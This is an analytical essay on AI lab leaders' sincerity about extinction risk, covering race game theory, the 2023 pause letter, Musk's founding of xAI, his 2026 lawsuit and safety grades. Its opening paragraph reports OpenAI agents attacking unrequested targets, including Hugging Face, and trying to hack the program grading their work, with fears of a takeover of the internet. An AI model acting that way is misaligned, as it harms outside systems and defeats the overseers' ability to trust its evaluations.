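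Two developments changed Amodei's mind about speed. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents had even tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

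This argument is reasonable for laboratory research. But the pause letter also called for time to write shared safety rules and set up outside audits and regulators, and legislators did not need a more capable model to start on those. California passed SB 53, its law on safety frameworks, two and a half years after the letter. A six-month delay in 2023 would probably also have pushed back everything that came later, so institutions would have been slightly better prepared for the models that frightened Amodei in 2026.

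Defenders can answer that a six-month pause would have delayed AI development by less than six months. Chips and research ideas would have kept accumulating during the pause (people in the field call this an overhang), and the laboratories could have used them to catch up quickly afterwards. Nobody knows how much of the delay would have remained.

Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants pacing, the word AI companies used in 2026 for slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. His plan begins with placing outside evaluators in each company, a step Anthropic committed to on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding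 with authoritarian ones.

In about eight months he went from calling a substantial slowdown untenable to calling it necessary. The facts had changed, so the shift is to his credit. But it makes the impossibility of coordination a less convincing excuse for the earlier years. If competitors can discuss limits in 2026, with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake, they might have managed it in 2023, when there was less to lose, though perhaps they needed a frightening incident first.

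### Two laboratories that would both rather wait

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, shows how someone can sincerely want everybody to slow down and still refuse to go first. In an example with two laboratories, each can race to build a more powerful model or wait until it has better safety methods. The first number in each cell is the laboratory's own payoff and the second is its rival's.

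| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Laboratory races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The laboratory and its rival face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. If the rival waits, the laboratory gets a payoff of 3 by waiting and 4 by racing. If the rival races, the laboratory gets 0 by waiting and 1 by racing. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had waited.

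A chief executive in this position can warn the world, ask for a rule that binds everyone, and train the next model without contradiction. Similarly, a voter can support higher taxes without voluntarily paying more than they owe. This is a serious problem for critics who say that the executives' words and deeds conflict, because there is no conflict if the payoffs are anything like these.

But this result depends on valuing racing alone at 4. Someone who fears extinction has reason to value it less, because if the winning model kills everyone, it kills the winner too. Suppose the value falls to 2. If the rival waits, the laboratory now does better by waiting, with 3 instead of 2. If the rival races, the laboratory still does better by racing, with 1 instead of 0. The right choice therefore depends on what the laboratory expects its rival to do.

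Let *p* be the probability that the rival waits. Waiting is worth 3*p* on average. Racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Waiting is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, which means when *p* is above one half. Any laboratory more than 50% sure that its rival will wait should wait too. (Strictly, the danger should also lower the payoffs when the rival races, because a rival's model would kill the waiting laboratory's staff as well. Taking 2 points off every outcome in which anybody races gives the same 50% threshold, since the laboratory cannot escape a racing rival's danger by either choice.)

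Fear of extinction weakens a laboratory's reason for racing, even though it is offered as an excuse. A laboratory that is frightened enough has nothing to gain from racing if the others hold back. It races because it does not trust them to do so.

Zarkesh thinks this has a bad effect on Anthropic. The company justifies pushing the frontier largely on the grounds that it does not trust its rivals to lead, so the more charitably it judges them, the harder its own acceleration is to defend. That gives it an incentive to keep thinking badly of them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports a similar observation from Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation began the September alarm. He described what "sometimes feels like" excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead. Two people who chose to leave are not a representative sample, but their accounts match what one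 would expect from the game. A company has a reason to continue if it puts *p* at 40% and a reason to stop if it puts *p* at 60%, and few people at a fast-growing company would enjoy arguing for the higher figure.

### Assurance and enforcement

Assurance is anything that raises *p*. Evaluators inside each company could confirm that a rival is keeping its word. Zarkesh also praises OpenAI for publishing its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well the models predict text. Laboratories normally keep these figures secret. He calls the disclosure "a true olive branch" but notes that OpenAI may expect to do well under a limit based on that measure.

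Promises help less if breaking them has few consequences. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment in its safety framework to pause on its own under certain conditions, and any rival relying on that commitment would have had to lower its estimate of *p*. In an online discussion of *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic's research institute, one reader proposed a stronger promise. Anyone who gave Anthropic $100 billion within a week would gain the right to sue if it broke or changed its safety framework within five years. The proposal was impractical, but the principle is sound, because competitors have much more reason to believe a promise that would be ruinous to break than one made in a blog post.

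In the original game, where racing alone yields 4 points, assurance is useless because a laboratory certain that its rival will wait will still race. Stopping it requires a penalty. If a government lowers the payoff from racing by 1.5 points, through fines or by blocking the finished model, racing against a rival that waits yields 2.5, less than the 3 from waiting. Racing against a rival that races yields −0.5, less than the 0 from waiting. Waiting is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so trust hardly matters.

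The federal agency that Amodei wanted in 2026 would have roughly this power. In August the software developer Simon Willison reproduced a statement in which Amodei, Jack Clark and others in the industry asked the United States to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) summarised the concern behind it as intense competition combined with faster progress. The request doesn't show whether a signatory is sincere, because both a sincere person caught in the first game and an insincere one who expected the government to do nothing would make it.

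### Critics who share the fear

Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though he did not accuse either of faking it. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

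He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company vested, although he still owned some in OpenAI. His criticism is less dramatic than most of the headlines, and harder to dismiss, because he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but expected that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners.

Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, shares the fear and has stayed. In the reply where he put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, he wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human, and that the company was not clearly on track to have one. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees were generally more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI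 could kill all humans* (2026). Pachocki of OpenAI said he believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Amodei promised to stop if Anthropic ever decided that nobody could build AI safely. That promise seems rather weak, because safe AI could be possible without anyone knowing how to build it, and Hubinger admits that nobody at Anthropic yet knows. A company could keep such a promise while taking almost any risk short of certain death. A more useful promise would name the evidence of safety the company must have before it trains the next model.

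The Next Web concluded that the exchange between Coxon and Hubinger exposed "not hypocrisy but a trap", since everyone involved seemed to believe in the risk and nobody believed they could stop alone. This describes the first game fairly, but it is a little generous to the people in it, who chose to enter and can leave, as Coxon did.

Other critics object that developers have no right to risk other people's lives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s, argued in *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* (2023) that if development continued everyone would die, including children "who did not choose this and did not do anything wrong". People cannot opt out of this risk the way passengers in Axios's Boeing comparison could refuse to board.

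A defender of the race argument will say that the public faces the risk whether or not Anthropic exists, and that Anthropic reduces it. Philosophers have long argued about this kind of reply. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who badly needs a job and is offered one developing chemical and biological weapons, which he abhors. If George refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and make more progress. Someone who judges actions only by their results will tell George to accept. Williams thought it also matters morally that George would be the one doing the work.

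The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he is not a deontologist (someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever their results), but that building superintelligence in these conditions looks wrong by that standard too. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), he argues that anyone who keeps building something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason".

Unlike the AI executives, George was also not going to become a billionaire. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, a longtime colleague of Yudkowsky's who posts online as So8res, asks whether being paid billions of dollars makes a moral difference (So8res, 2026). He does not claim to know the right choice in such dire circumstances, but he is confident that whoever takes on the job of building superintelligence has an even greater duty to "do everything in your power to *change the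 circumstances*". He complains that when the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject to Coxon and said that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that account almost immediately.

Soares's test is useful because a builder can partly pass it. Amodei's calls for a federal agency and for pacing count in his favour, but Anthropic's efforts to weaken California's SB 1047 count against him. A leader who really thought he was trapped would presumably answer Cooper's question with a plain yes, since public fear is one of the few things that could free him.

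One problem with the consent objection is that nobody can ask eight billion people for their consent. The nearest substitute is government approval. Amodei accepts this to some extent, since he writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". But a company that builds first and asks for rules later has already made part of the decision itself.

### Stopping alone

In autumn 2026, people who fear AI argued a good deal about whether a company should stop building it even if its rivals would not. The blogger Scott Alexander argued against this position, which he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He would prefer a global pause but expects that to fail, in which case he thinks humanity's chances depend on the companies that take alignment seriously. He thinks they should build up a lead, pause just before AI becomes too dangerous to control, use the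 lead for safety research, and release their model at the last moment before careless rivals catch up. This plan requires a lead, which a company that had already stopped would not have.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered with a version of the golden rule, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted the same way. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he sees little practical difference between Alexander's careful plan and the crude nationalism of technology entrepreneurs who just want America to win. In his view, the argument in both is that "we are the good guys" and so must build dangerous AI before the bad guys do.

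History supports Buterin here. Altman proposed OpenAI because he did not want Google to get there first, and Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to found a company that would put safety first. Each founder thought he would be more careful than the last, and each added a competitor to the race. At most one of them can be right about being the most careful, but one could be, and outsiders can check some of the claims, for example by comparing the companies' safety tests. Buterin's argument shows that no company should get credit for carefulness on its own word, but not that all the companies are equally dangerous.

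*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply and disagrees with it. Alexander said that his first choice had always been a pause agreed by everyone, and his second a pause among the most safety-minded companies. The dispute is therefore narrower than it sounded, since both sides want a joint pause and differ about what to do without one.

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks the debate missed the best option. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a leading company stop its capabilities research on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and products rather than dismiss them, and resume if nobody follows. Alexander had treated a promise to pause if others do as easier to get than an actual pause. Irving doubts this because keeping such a promise requires a company to act on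 ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies rarely do.

The payoffs from the first game allow a rough estimate of when Irving's plan would be worth trying. Suppose the game repeats with every generation of models. A laboratory that waits for one round while its rival races gets 0 instead of 1, so it loses 1 point. If the rival then joins in and both wait for the next ten rounds, the laboratory gets 3 instead of 1 in each round, a total gain of 20 points. The attempt is worthwhile if it has more than a 5% chance of success. That estimate is too optimistic, since a company that loses a round may stay behind. If a failed attempt also lost the laboratory half a point in each of the next ten rounds, the chance of success would have to be above 24%.

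A reader's comment on *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate history* suggests why the chance might be small. In the story, Anthropic pauses alone and five influential countries immediately sign a joint statement. The commenter thought that in reality the pause would look irrational, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would carry on, and safety research at Anthropic would more or less collapse. Irving's plan avoids some of this because it keeps the staff and the income from existing products.

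Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks the odds of success do not matter. He compares the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Amodei's first essay on pacing struck him as an offer to slow down to 50 when the driver ought to stop. After Anthropic announced in November that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If AI needs six more generations to escape human control, six waits of 14 days would delay that by 84 days. Amodei would like a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days but will not adopt one alone. Häggström thinks this violates an obvious principle, that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid it, "and do so unconditionally".

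The analogy of the car in the fog has only one car, but the race argument involves several, and everyone on Earth is a passenger in all of them. If one driver stops and another still goes over the edge at the same moment as before, nobody has gained any time. Under Häggström's principle, Anthropic should stop only if stopping would give the world some chance of a delay. It probably would, but to what extent depends on how much Anthropic speeds up other developers.

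### How much the founders sped up the race

Some critics think Anthropic's founders did their greatest harm before the company existed. At OpenAI, Amodei co-led the team that made GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several of his colleagues in that work later helped found Anthropic. In January 2020, members of the group published a paper showing that language models improve predictably with more parameters, data and computation. This paper on scaling laws was good science, and every competitor could learn from it where to spend money.

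The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book on OpenAI that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer at once. Researchers at the time considered a few dozen chips a lot, and some colleagues argued for scaling up more gradually. Amodei thought OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but not release the result immediately. The lead was supposed to allow time for safety work, which is close to the plan Alexander defended six years later.

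OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. DeepMind put more resources into language models, and Google treated the release of ChatGPT in 2022 as an emergency. One critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and rivals' behaviour gives this guess some support. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind the GPT models, and some of its researchers wanted to train one giant model, but its leaders refused until a competitor frightened them. However, researchers inside Google and Meta were already asking for money to train such a model, so somebody would probably have tried before long.

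If the critics are right, people who believed AI was "coming regardless" helped make that true. But this history does not settle what Anthropic should do now. OpenAI probably sped up AI development much more by entering a field with hardly any serious competitors than one extra competitor does when OpenAI and Google are already racing each other.

Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's present effect is still large. He says the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. In his view, it has put pressure on OpenAI and Google to focus on the same goal, and its suspicion of competitors and China has hampered cooperation. He credits Anthropic for its alignment research, work with politicians and recent sacrifices, but still finds its net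 effect on the world hard to justify.

### Whether building raises or lowers the risk

Zarkesh's doubt concerns a calculation that nobody can do precisely, but an example shows how it works. Suppose the risk of extinction would be 20% if Anthropic did not exist, and that its safety work, including whatever its rivals copy, cuts this to 16%. But its models also speed up the whole field, which leaves less time to solve the remaining problems. If the extra speed adds 2 points, the risk is 18% and building helps, but if it adds 5, the risk is 21% and building harms.

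With eight billion people alive, building saves an average of 160 million lives in the first case and loses an average of 80 million in the second. A sincere person who believed in the first case might feel obliged to build, while one who believed in the second could hardly do anything worse. The two cases differ by only 3 percentage points in one estimate, and no method can measure the risk of extinction that precisely. Intelligent people who are equally afraid can therefore reach opposite conclusions, and some work at Anthropic while others protest outside it.

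It is disputed how much of the safety benefit would have happened anyway. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and theirs have a similar structure. A Race to the Top would produce this similarity, but according to *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026), so would pressure from regulators on all three companies. Governments were asking for such policies at the time, around the first international summits on AI safety. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long and mostly hostile analysis, still accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. This is better evidence than Amodei's own claim because it comes from a critic.

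Dubach suggests testing the Race to the Top by comparing how fast new capabilities and safety practices spread between companies. On the evidence up to May 2026, he judged that capabilities were spreading faster. That is discouraging for the Race to the Top but does not refute it, because a safety practice that arrives late may still do some good.

In October, Amodei told the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the forces behind the Race to the Top are "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier (reply reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). But he concedes in his November essay that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and that the "top" is itself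 nowhere near safe enough.

In the same example, suppose that from second place Anthropic's safety work cuts the risk by 3 points instead of 4, while its models add back only half a point instead of 2. The risk is then 17.5%, lower than the 18% when Anthropic leads. So even if Anthropic does more good than harm by building, it might do better by building a little more slowly. Amodei would have to show that the leader's extra influence reduces the risk by more than its extra speed adds, and so far he has mostly said that this is his experience.

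The size of Anthropic's lead also poses a problem for both sides. CA23 describes the company's real strategy as racing to the most capable AI it can control and then using its lead to work on alignment. Amodei says he is not running that race. CA23 predicts a lead of less than a month, which is very little time to solve a problem for which Hubinger says there is no plan. But a short lead means that rivals would soon reach the same point without Anthropic, so its models directly advance the frontier by only a few weeks. Critics who say both that the lead is too short to be useful and that Anthropic has greatly accelerated the field have to rely on its indirect effects, such as the pressure it puts on rivals and the investment it attracts. Those effects are real but much harder to measure.

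This dispute stems from a disagreement about how difficult alignment is. Mowshowitz points out that Amodei's strategy makes sense only if competent management and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. If they can, a careful developer can do a lot of good. Yudkowsky thinks that superintelligence built with anything like present methods kills everyone, whoever builds it. If he is right, replacing a careless developer with a careful one might lower the risk from 95% to 94%, and almost all the hope lies in not building it. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, is closer to Yudkowsky on this than his new position might suggest. Axios reported that he told readers he expects humanity to "permanently lose control of it" if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment.

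The people at Anthropic who make these estimates also stand to gain from one of the answers. Zarkesh writes that he did not appreciate how motivated his own reasoning was until he had left. The company's calculation may still be right, but its conclusion deserves a discount because it depends on 3 points and was reached by people whose fortunes and self-respect depend on it. If the discount is more than 2 points, the favourable case in the example is no longer favourable.

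## Elon Musk's pause signature and the founding of xAI

Unlike Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, Elon Musk signed the pause letter, which asked AI developers to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. He had registered his own AI company less than two weeks earlier. Musk's critics can point to the letter he signed, while critics of the other three have to argue about how someone who fears AI ought to act.

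### From a Nevada filing to Grok

Musk incorporated a company called X.AI in Nevada on 9 March 2023. State records named him as its only director, according to the business news site Verdict. The pause letter is dated 22 March, 13 days later. Musk's signature listed his jobs at SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter but not his new company. The Musk Foundation was also a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

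By mid-April, the Financial Times had reported that Musk planned a startup to compete with OpenAI (Fortune, 2023). The newspaper's unnamed sources said he was discussing funding with investors in Tesla and SpaceX and had acquired thousands of Nvidia processors for the project (Metz and McBride, 2023, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*).

On 16 June, at a technology conference in France, Musk said, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause". Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* that he had wanted to say "for the record" that he thought developers should pause.

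Musk publicly launched the company as xAI on 12 July. Most of the 12 men on its founding team had worked at Google or DeepMind. Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had published the extinction statement six weeks earlier, was an adviser. Two days after the launch, Musk said that xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*).

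xAI released its first model, Grok, in early November. A user on X (the renamed Twitter) pointed out that Musk had called for a pause only months before. Musk replied that he had signed the letter knowing it was "futile", and had just wanted to be "on record as recommending a pause", as Benzinga reported.

Reid Hoffman had told Metz and McBride in July that he was a little suspicious of anyone who signed a call for a pause while speeding up their own work. Hoffman had co-founded another AI company, Inflection AI, and was about to compete with Musk, but that doesn't affect whether his criticism is right.

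### What the letter would have stopped

Pixel Envy's *Grok This* gives the best technical defence of Musk, though it doesn't accept that defence. The signers of the pause letter wanted a halt of at least six months, and Grok appeared more than seven months after the letter. They also wanted the halt to apply only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, and xAI rated Grok between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The part of this defence about the six months is weak. No leading developer began the pause, and the signers had wanted developers to use it to write shared safety rules, which did not exist by November. The letter also covered training rather than release, and xAI must have trained Grok some time before releasing it. The part about GPT-4 is much stronger. The letter allowed anyone to train a model weaker than GPT-4, even during the pause. Later versions of Grok were far more powerful than GPT-4,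 but by then the six months had passed. So Musk does not seem to have done the specific thing he asked others not to do.

The same limit explains why competitors were suspicious. A pause would have stopped OpenAI from training its next big model, which would have been more powerful than GPT-4, but a newcomer with no model could have kept working. Suppose OpenAI was 24 months ahead of X.AI and stood still for six months while X.AI kept going. Its lead would have shrunk to 18 months. The real gain would have been smaller, because OpenAI could still have done research during the pause. Musk was unusually well placed to benefit from the limit, although the Future of Life Institute published the letter, not Musk. The limit also had an innocent reason, because the signers were most worried about the most powerful models.

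Pixel Envy rejects the technical defence because of how xAI advertised Grok. The company promised a chatbot with "a rebellious streak" that would answer "spicy" questions most other systems refuse. Pixel Envy argues that nobody who agreed with the letter's intent would launch such a product. That seems a bit strong, because a rude chatbot weaker than GPT-4 was not going to cause human extinction. But the advertising does suggest that xAI saw its competitors' caution as a weakness it could exploit.

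### Why he might have signed

Mike Rhodes, who runs a British marketing agency, told Verdict that a cynic might think Musk wanted AI stopped until his own project had caught up. Musk had reason to feel left behind. He had helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, and in a CNBC interview in May 2023 he called himself "a huge idiot" for it, according to Pastis (2023), in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*

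Musk expected nobody to pause, so he can't have expected a pause to slow his rivals down, as this theory requires. His pessimism was also reasonable. That March, Pichai said the letter's backers probably meant it as a conversation starter, and Hinton thought the research would happen in China instead, as Mollman noted.

However, Musk described his expectations only after the pause had failed, and someone whose plan to slow OpenAI had failed would have said much the same. His signature could also hurt OpenAI without a pause, by making the company look reckless to customers and regulators. Since signing took little effort, even a small chance of slowing OpenAI would have made it worthwhile. His use of the word "futile" makes the cynical theory less likely but doesn't refute it.

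Musk gave a more flattering explanation on the day he launched xAI. In a public conversation with two members of Congress, he said he would "press pause" on digital superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way", according to NBC San Diego. This race argument is coherent, and Altman had made almost the same one to him in May 2015.

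The dates fit this explanation only moderately well. Incorporating a company is cheap, and the founder can leave it unused. Buying thousands of processors is a much bigger commitment. At $10,000 each, 5,000 would cost $50 million. If Musk ordered them before he signed, he was preparing to race while asking others to stop. If he ordered them afterwards, he gave the pause about three weeks at most. That was long enough to see that no leading laboratory had stopped, but he can't have tried very hard to change their minds in that time.

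Musk's own explanation, that he wanted a public record of his view, is compatible with both theories. It makes the signature nearly worthless as evidence of fear, because someone who expects a request to have no effect risks nothing by making it. A person who already intended to build AI would also find such a record useful, because he could later say he had advised against it.

Musk's record would be much more convincing if he had also disclosed that he had just started an AI company and promised that it would respect the letter's limit. The promise would have required little of him, since X.AI had no model anywhere near GPT-4. He asked other AI companies to stop without telling the letter's readers that he was about to become a competitor. This omission supports the charge of hypocrisy in 2023 better than anything xAI built that year.

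### Evidence that he meant the warning

Musk feared AI long before he founded xAI. In a 2014 speech at MIT, he compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". In 2017 he told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation in a way that car accidents, plane crashes and faulty drugs were not. He also asked for regulation. That August he wrote on Twitter that AI was vastly more of a risk than North Korea.

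When Musk gave his 2017 warnings, he was on OpenAI's board and had supplied most of its early money. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, later suggested that Musk's worries about safety grew whenever somebody else was in control. The warnings that Pastis collected don't fit that pattern well, since Musk was alarmed both when he had a leading laboratory and when he did not. The remedies he proposed fit it better, because he wanted oversight of the industry in 2017 and asked for a halt only in 2023, when other people owned all the leading laboratories.

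In August 2024, shortly before California's legislature passed SB 1047, Musk wrote on X that the state should probably pass it, though he found the decision hard. OpenAI and Google opposed the bill. xAI was then building a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, big enough to train models above the bill's threshold, so Musk was asking for legal duties that would soon have applied to his own company.

Musk's support for the bill is better evidence of his sincerity than his pause signature, because the bill had a real chance of becoming law and did not favour developers that were behind. Its duties would have burdened xAI about as much as OpenAI, which weakens the cynical reading that Musk wanted to annoy a company he was suing at the time. A company trying to catch up also usually has less time to spare for paperwork. Newsom vetoed the bill, so it ended up placing no burden on Musk.

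### What the 2026 trial added

Musk's suit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. He accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the non-profit the three had helped found. Under questioning by his own lawyer, he argued that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it. He said the builders of artificial general intelligence should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns".

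Musk later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. He did not have to elaborate. SpaceX, his rocket company, had bought xAI in February and was preparing to sell shares, and American securities rules limit what a company's leaders can say before such a sale.

The clearest contradiction in Musk's record is that he has testified that companies seeking a profit can't build AI safely, yet he owns one. When Savitt asked him what he knew about OpenAI's safety procedures, Musk answered that the company could not be safe because it sought to make a profit. By that standard, xAI can't be safe either. The race argument can excuse a developer who believes that a careful company lowers the risk, but it is a much weaker defense for someone with Musk's view of for-profit companies. Musk could reply that a non-profit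 can no longer raise enough money to compete, but OpenAI gave more or less the same reason for the change he was suing over.

The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, noticed the problem too, remarking that despite the risks he described, Musk was "creating a company that is in the exact same space", according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. Critics should not make too much of this, because it was an aside to the lawyers before the jury came in and not a ruling on Musk's honesty. She had also warned the lawyers that the trial was not about whether AI is dangerous.

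The verdict doesn't settle Musk's motives either. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *Musk’s Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI’s Struggles* that on 18 May the jury took less than two hours to reject the suit unanimously, because Musk had missed the three-year deadline for filing it. That finding was enough to end the case, but it isn't evidence that Musk was lying about his fears or that Altman was telling the truth about his own.

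### "Dario is right"

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his call for AI companies to slow down. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Altman agreed within hours and promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI, as Amodei had promised to do at Anthropic. Musk's whole response was "Dario is right".

Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, complained that Musk lost nothing by posting these three words. Two days after the essay, President Trump called its premise a "sick conspiracy", and Grech wrote on 17 September that neither Musk nor Altman had since defended the position they had endorsed. Musk had something to lose by annoying the president, so a public defence would have been stronger evidence of his sincerity than the original post.

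As in 2023, Musk endorsed a slowdown while his company was behind. In May, Grok trailed OpenAI's latest model by about five months, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Ostrovsky, and slower progress at the frontier would have made it easier to catch up. But that same month xAI had agreed to rent Anthropic all the computing power at Colossus 1, xAI's first big data centre. Musk had once called Anthropic "evil", but after meeting its staff he wrote that nobody had "set off my evil detector". A slowdown that reduced Anthropic's need for chips could cost him rent. Since he could gain or lose financially from a slowdown, his endorsement is weak evidence of either cynicism or sincerity.

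His company does not appear to have slowed down. It released Grok 4.6 on 12 August (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026). Grok 4.7 followed 40 days later, on 21 September, nine days after Musk's post. It had a new base model (the version that comes out of pretraining), and the company had trained it for longer on harder tasks. SpaceX presented it as its most capable model so far (Deutscher, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, 2026).

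Musk had promised nothing, and the company must have done nearly all the training before Amodei published his essay, so it would be unfair to call that release a broken promise. The models the company trained next are a better test. In April Musk had said that it was training seven models at once at its newer data centre, Colossus 2, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. Grok 5, which he had planned to release in the first quarter of 2026, still had not appeared by 7 December, according to the Chinese site 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026).

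The delay lasted more than eight months, but the company seems to have been trying to end it as soon as possible. Its engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting the software for training and running its models. On 10 November, two months after agreeing with Amodei, Musk admitted that the forthcoming Grok 4.8 was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He thought Grok 5 should be better than Opus, perhaps in another two or three months.

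### xAI's safety record

Musk would have some defence if xAI had moved fast but been more careful than its rivals. The most convenient comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), in which reviewers graded nine developers on the American school scale.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | C | C | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D− |
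| Current harms | B− | C | C | F |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D |

No company did well on existential safety, the area closest to the extinction statement, but xAI was behind the other three in every row. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), xAI had dropped from fourth place to seventh since the previous edition, and Meta had taken fourth. Meta, run by Zuckerberg, who finds other developers' talk too full of doom, therefore has a better safety grade than xAI, whose founder, Musk, signed the pause letter.

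The institute that produced these grades also published the pause letter and had taken money from Musk's foundation, so it had no obvious reason to be hard on him. The grades may still be unfair, because outsiders can more easily give credit for safety work that a company publishes. xAI has been poor at publishing its safety work. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report (Fortune, 2025), although it now publishes such reports. The index also came out before Grok 4.7, which xAI says set records on two tests of whether a model blocks requests for help with malicious biology and hacking.

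Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025, sued the company in June 2026, claiming that it fired him for raising safety concerns. Kim says he repeatedly complained that xAI did not prioritize safety, and that he feared Grok might help spread information about weapons of mass destruction (Сизов, 2026, *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*). These are one side's allegations in an employment dispute, but they concern the kind of danger Musk himself warns about.

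Three American states have sued Grok's owners over a more immediate harm, accusing them of letting it produce sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States* (Puri, 2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026. New Mexico followed on 1 December with a suit that also names Musk personally. Its attorney general says the companies ignored years of warnings, according to *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (MadRobot, 2026). No court has ruled on these claims. Blocking such images is a different problem from keeping control of a superintelligence, and probably a much easier one, so the accusations reflect badly on a company that says it can handle the harder problem.

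Musk gave his latest reason for building AI in August 2026, when he told employees of Cursor, a software company SpaceX had just bought, that AI will inevitably become too advanced for humans to control and that SpaceX must therefore build it before others do. Landymore (2026) argued in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* that this made "zero sense", because if nobody can control the technology, it shouldn't matter who builds it first.

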